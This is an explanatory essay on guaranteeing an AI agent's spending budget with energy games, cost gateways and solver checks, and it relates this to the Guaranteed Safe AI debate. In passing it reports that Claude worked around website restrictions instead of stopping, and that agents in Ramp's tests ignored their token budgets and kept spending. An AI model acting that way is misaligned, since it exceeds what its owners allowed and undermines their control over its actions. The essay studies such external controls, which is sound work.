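An agent with a filter still needs a cap. If the environment does something that isn't in the graph, the agent may end up outside the winning set, where the filter may block every move. For example, an unexpected charge of one call at (0, 2) leaves the agent with (0, 1), where the filter blocks every move. The cap would still allow one more sale, so the owner should decide in advance whether the agent may continue under the cap alone or must stop at once.

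## Does a solved game guarantee the deployed agent's budget?

A solved game guarantees an agent's budgets only if the game matches the deployment. The argument has six premises.

1. The graph contains every move that the agent and its environment can make.
2. No move costs more, or brings in less, than its weight allows for.
3. The agent knows its levels when it chooses a move, or at least never overestimates them.
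4. The agent makes only moves that keep it in the winning set.
5. Nobody else draws on the same balances.
6. The solver's winning set is correct, and it contains the agent's starting position and budget.

Therefore, the agent never overdraws a budget.

The proof starts with the agent in the winning set, where it picks a move that keeps it there after any listed response. The real response is on the list and uses no more than its weight, and nothing else draws on the resources, so the agent's real levels stay in the set. The same reasoning applies to every later move. If the agent underestimates its levels, a move that is safe for the estimate is also safe for the real levels, unless a resource has a strict ceiling.

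The mathematics is sound, so any doubt concerns the premises, which are about software, contracts and people. No published work seems to have solved an energy game for a language-model agent's budgets, so applying the theory to such agents is an inference that depends on separate evidence for each premise.

### The nearest published guarantees

The closest result is in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026). Their system gives each sub-agent a budget with six entries: iterations, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. Before any model runs, a program checks that an agent's own costs plus the budgets it hands out don't exceed its budget. In their example, the lead agent has 100 calls and 500,000 tokens, and gives its three sub-agents a total of 100 calls and 160,000 tokens. Under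 their rule, the lead agent then can't make any calls itself.

The proof assumes that each use of a tool has a fixed cost, that every run ends, and that the agent has finitely many actions to choose from. If costs are random, the guarantee covers only the expected total. Budgets never refill and no opponent picks the responses, so the check needs only addition and comparison.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, limit the number of attempts instead. Each step v of a task allows at most m_v attempts, and a failed step can send work back to an earlier one at most R times in the whole run. The total number of attempts is then at most

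(R + 1) × (the sum of all m_v).

Four steps, with three attempts at each and R = 2, allow 36 attempts. If each attempt costs at most ten cents, the owner knows before the run that it will cost at most $3.60. The limit R has to cover the whole run. If each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever without either counter running out.

*The Energy Society* (2026) looks more like an energy game. Its language-model agents use energy for every token, gain energy by solving jobs, and shut down when they run out. But it is a simulation, so it can show how agents behave but not whether an agent could always survive. In a game against a hostile environment, an agent would lose from any starting credit unless other agents donated energy, because failed jobs and idling both use energy.

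Ye and Tan leave formal verification of their contracts to future work. They suggest building on research into resource-bounded agents, which includes the logics for coalitions with budgets.

### Moves that nobody listed

Nobody can draw a graph of everything an agent might do on the open web, because the agent can meet responses its owner never thought of and take unexpected actions of its own. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

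For a budget, the graph can leave out anything that doesn't affect a balance. Suppose every paid request goes through a *gateway*, a program that holds the access keys and payment details and keeps them from the agent. The gateway accepts a few kinds of request, each with a maximum cost, and refuses all others. A new way to fill in a form is then not a new move in the game, because the form has no price. The environment also has few moves. A request either returns after using some amount up to the maximum, or fails in a way that leaves the cost unclear, in which case the gateway counts the maximum against the budget.

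A graph like this *overapproximates* the real situation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and perhaps more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees. The model can be right without giving the exact value, and that bound may be all a safety proof needs.

However, a graph containing only costs may not be worth solving, because a simple counter is enough if the agent can stop for free. Income and unfinished obligations make a game useful, but they depend on the world beyond the gateway. The gateway can block spending, but it can't make a customer pay. In the example where the agent sells reports and buys calls, suppose some buyers take the report without paying. A sale can then have weight (0, −1), and no starting credit is enough for the agent to run forever.

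The owner can sometimes rule out such a response by changing the order of events. If customers must pay before the agent prepares their report, a refusal has weight (0, 0) and the agent waits. The owner has less control over other facts, such as how many calls it takes to finish or undo a data move. That number depends on the customer's system, so the 40 calls reserved for it may no longer be enough if the customer adds a login step.

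Agents might one day learn their own graphs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn to predict its surroundings while building a symbolic model that a program can verify. The agent would correct the model when events differ from it, but that may be too late for a budget, because the first unexpected charge can overdraw an account. A learned graph would still need a gateway that enforces maximum costs.

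### Costs above the weights

A weight that is slightly too low can cause a limited or unlimited shortfall, depending on the game. In the three-step task with at most four attempts, an extra call per attempt adds at most four calls, which the owner can cover with a small reserve. In the game where an agent answers customers' questions, a call to the large model costs three units, and customers pay at least three, the discounted price. If the cost of a call rises to four, the agent loses one unit on every customer with a discount, and no reserve lasts forever. An agent that must run indefinitely therefore needs a strategy that gains a little in each cycle, even in the worst case.

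Price changes are the most obvious risk. The owner can agree on prices for the length of a run, or have the gateway stop when the price list changes. Khan points out that costs can also rise less visibly if a provider changes its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, because the same text may then count as more tokens at the same price per token.

If a request can cost seven cents and the software may resend it twice without notifying the gateway, the request's weight must be −21 cents to cover all three attempts. Turning off automatic retries lets the gateway approve each attempt separately.

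A charge belongs to the move that causes it, even if it is billed later. This works only if the charge has a limit. Storing a file at one cent a day has no maximum cost if nobody ever deletes it. The gateway could instead sell the agent 30 days of storage for 30 cents and delete the file afterwards.

Even without a length limit, the amount of text a model can handle at once caps its output, but that cap can be very high. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), single requests reached about 244,000 tokens, out of a usable maximum of 258,000. An owner who can't limit the output would have to reserve nearly the full maximum for every request. If the budget were 200,000 tokens, the gateway would refuse even the first request.

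High estimates are safe but wasteful. Khan tried safety margins from 1 to 3 times the basic estimate in 75 runs of one task. No run overspent, but what Khan calls capital efficiency fell from 60% to 30% as the margin grew. An owner may prefer a tighter estimate that is occasionally too low, but the guarantee is then only probabilistic.

A provider's own spending limit can serve as a backup only if the provider refuses requests once the limit is reached. If it only sends an email at a threshold, the agent can keep spending until somebody reads it. Khan mentions a payment service, ATXP, that enforces a hard limit by rejecting an agent's requests when the agent's wallet is empty. Even a hard limit can allow some overspending if the provider updates its totals late or doesn't count requests in progress. An owner can check for this by setting a one-dollar limit on a test account and trying to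 exceed it.

### Balances that arrive late

Providers report a request's total use only after the request finishes, even if the model's answer arrives word by word, as Ye and Tan note. Khan warns that if the agent cancels the request partway through, the provider may never report the total.

An owner who relies on the provider's account page must allow for delays in updating the balance. Suppose the page shows $100 remaining but can be an hour behind, and the agent can spend up to 50 cents a minute. The agent may already have spent another $30, so it can count on only $70. If nobody knows how long the delay can be, the owner can't work out a safe figure from the page.

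The gateway avoids this problem by keeping its own record and reserving the most that each request could use. The recorded level then never falls by more than the game allows for, so it stays in the winning set, and the real level is at least as high.

Requests whose real cost stays unknown gradually make the recorded balance too low. If ten requests out of 1,000 time out, and each used three of the seven cents reserved for it, the agent can't use 40 cents of its unspent budget. The owner can release this money after comparing the record with the bill.

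The record must also survive a crash. In Zhang's system, an action can take effect before the software records how much of the budget the action used. If the recording then fails, the system can't undo the action, so it keeps the reservation open until somebody resolves it.

Without such a record, the agent would be playing a game with hidden levels, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a sufficient starting credit exists for such games. The gateway's cautious estimate turns it back into an ordinary energy game.

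### Agents that ignore their budgets

An agent may not follow the strategy that the solver found. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) describes tests of how closely agents watch their token use. The main agent, GPT-5.4, worked on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, with 50,000 tokens for each task. Its prompt included a counter of the remaining tokens and a warning that the task would fail if they ran out. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget, and neither token use nor success rates changed noticeably. Rewarding the agents for using fewer tokens made no visible difference. When Ramp gave them a tool for requesting a larger budget, they never used it in over 5,000 turns.

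Ramp then made the agent decide at the limit whether to continue. It chose to continue 97% of the time when that was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both options neutrally. The agent had permission to extend its budget and instructions to finish the task, so it wasn't disobeying. The difference between the two rates shows that the wording of a prompt can change how much an agent spends.

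In a further test, Ramp had a separate model decide whether to allow more tokens, based on the task and a summary of the work so far. Half of the 100 tasks would succeed with more tokens and half would fail, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The six models tested were right in 49% to 67% of cases. When Ramp told them each task's chance of success, all six were right every time. When a supposed colleague gave them bad advice, their accuracy fell to between 6% and 52%.

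Ramp sells software for managing company spending, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that spending controls belong outside the agent. It also overstates one result when it writes that four of the six models approved more spending "in almost every case", since its table implies that they did so only 53% to 59% of the time.

Independent research also finds that agents predict their own resource use poorly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on four kinds of task, then replayed each run and asked the same model, step by step, how much more it would need or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that failed, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget and usually recognized the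 failure only in the last fifth.

One of the tasks was to manage a warehouse with linked budgets for money, time and storage space. The best model's estimated range contained the true remaining resource use only half the time. The models' warnings were still useful. Stopping runs that a model labeled impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

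Other agents do respond to budget information. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, 10 of 24 runs hit the token limit without a notice about the budget, compared with 2 of 16 with one. The groups are small, so this could be chance, but energy use per solved task also fell by about 40%. Training may help further. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) develops rewards for agents that must adapt to different budgets. Its prompts show the agent how many tokens remain after each step and instruct it to announce how many it will use next.

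Better habits can save money, but they can't guarantee that every play stays within budget. An agent that makes a permitted move 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 1,000 permitted moves in a row. The strategy must therefore sit outside the model, as a filter in the gateway that refuses any move that isn't permitted. The filter only compares numbers, so it doesn't have to judge whether a task is worth more money, which was difficult for Ramp's models.

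An agent that ignores its budget can still waste all of it. In the power electronics study, 26 of 48 output files were identical to the empty template because the agent had used up its tokens before writing anything. Doubling the token budget to 230,000 reduced the energy used per solved task by a factor of 8 to 14.

The filter also has to be switched on and working. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six limits in their own work that they had declared but not enforced. Owners can test for this by sending requests that the filter should refuse.

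### Other people's spending

An agent can follow its strategy perfectly and still run out of budget, because a colleague who uses the same access key, a second agent, or a subscription that renews automatically can empty the account. The owner can also lower the budget halfway through a run. Rate limits can cause the same problem if a provider counts all of an organization's calls together.

Separate accounts, like those in Uber's limits, are the simplest solution. When several agents must share an account, the gateway can give each a fixed part of it, as Talluri and colleagues do. The gateway must also stop two agents from spending the same money at once, a problem Khan identifies in 11 of the collected reports.

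The owner can also include other people's use of the account in the game. If colleagues may use up to 20 calls in total, the environment gets moves that use those calls, and the agent needs at most 20 extra calls in its starting credit. If colleagues may use any number of calls, no starting credit is enough, because they can always exhaust the account. A shared account therefore needs either a limit for each user or a gateway that all users must go through.

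### Checking the solver's answer

Solvers are complicated programs and can have bugs. The owner doesn't have to trust them, because a much simpler program can check their answers.

In the question-answering example, suppose a solver reports that the agent needs three units at Start, three at Small and none at Large. The checker makes five comparisons.

| Position | Claimed need | Move | Level afterwards | Need at the next position |
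|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | call the large model | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 3 | customer pays | 5 | 3 |
| Small | 3 | customer refuses to pay | 3 | 3 |
| Large | 0 | customer pays in full | 5 | 3 |
| Large | 0 | customer gets a discount | 3 | 3 |

At least one move must pass the check at Start, where the agent chooses, and every move must pass at the other two positions. The remaining energy then always covers what the next position requires, so an agent that starts with three units can keep going forever. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found these numbers.

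Suppose a faulty solver reports that two units are enough at Start. The large model uses three, so the agent would have to call the small one, which leaves it with one unit. The report passes the check only if the solver also reports that one unit is enough at Small. But a customer there can refuse to pay, which returns the agent to Start with one unit instead of the two reported as enough. The check therefore rejects the false report even if the solver adjusts its other numbers to fit.

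With several resources, each position has a list of minimal credits, and the level after a move must cover at least one entry on the next position's list. For the game with a surge price of (−2, +3), the checker accepts the claimed list at the agent's position, which is (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). If the surge price is really (−2, +1), the checker rejects the list, because a purchase from (2, 0) can leave the agent with (0, 1), which covers none of the entries.

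A list that passes is safe even if a low ceiling has made the solver leave out some winning credits.

Checking is fast if the list is short enough to store. For 10,000 positions with 100 entries each, three moves per position and three resources, the checker needs at most 900 million comparisons of single numbers, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. The hardest games need much longer lists. If every winnable game had a list of polynomial length, the given-credit problem would be in NP, which contradicts the proof that it is 2EXPTIME-complete.

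The checker can confirm only that the answer fits the graph and weights it received. Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, makes a general version of this point about verification in *Safeguarded AI*. As computers take over the search for proofs, people have to trust the specification and its assumptions, so those need the most careful review.

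### Why a budget is easier to guarantee than safety

These six premises raise questions that researchers have also debated for AI safety as a whole. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests can find failures in an AI system but can't rule them out. It proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the risk. The world model should cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, overestimate what might happen. In an energy game, the graph and its weights are the world model, "no level falls below zero" is the specification, and the program that checks the winning set is the verifier.

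Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs would apply only to rough models of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified its software but couldn't prove that it would land safely. Dickson also argued that nobody could measure the world in enough detail to build a more exact model, and that a buyer couldn't be sure that a proof described the machine in front of them.

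According to the reply, every guarantee does depend on a model, but the model doesn't have to be exact. It can state cautious limits, and a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system when events don't fit the model. Monitoring is still useful alongside a proof because the proof covers only what follows from its premises, and a monitor can show when one of them has failed. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe adds, in an online reply to Dickson, that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow for a stated probability of harm.

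Zac Hatfield-Dodds is also skeptical, and says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build formally verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

The programme has since moved closer to the area where both sides see value. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI models because general ones had improved so quickly. It planned instead to build broader verification tools, and a formally verified firewall was a leading candidate for a demonstration. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that applications would initially focus on cybersecurity, and that early international agreement on letting powerful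 AI act only through verified gatekeepers had become less likely.

Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but thought that models and specifications would remain the harder part. The hundreds of open problems that OpenAI's systems solved in October 2026 strongly support his expectation about proofs. Models and specifications are less of an obstacle for budgets.

An overdraft is much easier to define than harm, because a balance is either below zero or not, while people can disagree about whether a misleading but true statement harms anyone. The starting conditions are also easy to measure, since they are a few numbers in an account. Predicting how a new virus affects a human body, by comparison, would require far more data.

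The owner can also make parts of the model true by enforcing them. For example, a gateway can refuse every request that isn't in the graph, whereas no one can make a virus behave as a simulation predicts. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify what is safe. A budget proof doesn't require interpreting what the agent writes, as long as there is a limit on the resources each request can use.

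The equivalent of Dickson's lander is an agent whose gateway works correctly but whose bill is higher than its records show. The owner can detect this by comparing the bill with the records, and can limit the loss by keeping only a fixed prepaid balance in the account. Neither remedy has a close counterpart for a released virus.

An outsider can also check afterwards whether the agent kept to its budget. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep a log in which each line contains a *hash* of the line before it, a short code that changes if anyone edits that line. Someone who changed an old entry would have to recompute every later hash. No later line contains the last line's hash, so someone outside the system must store a copy of it. An auditor could then compare such a log with the provider's bill without trusting the agent's owner.

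A budget guarantee doesn't make an agent safe in other ways. An agent with ten API calls left can use one to delete a customer's database and stay within its budget.
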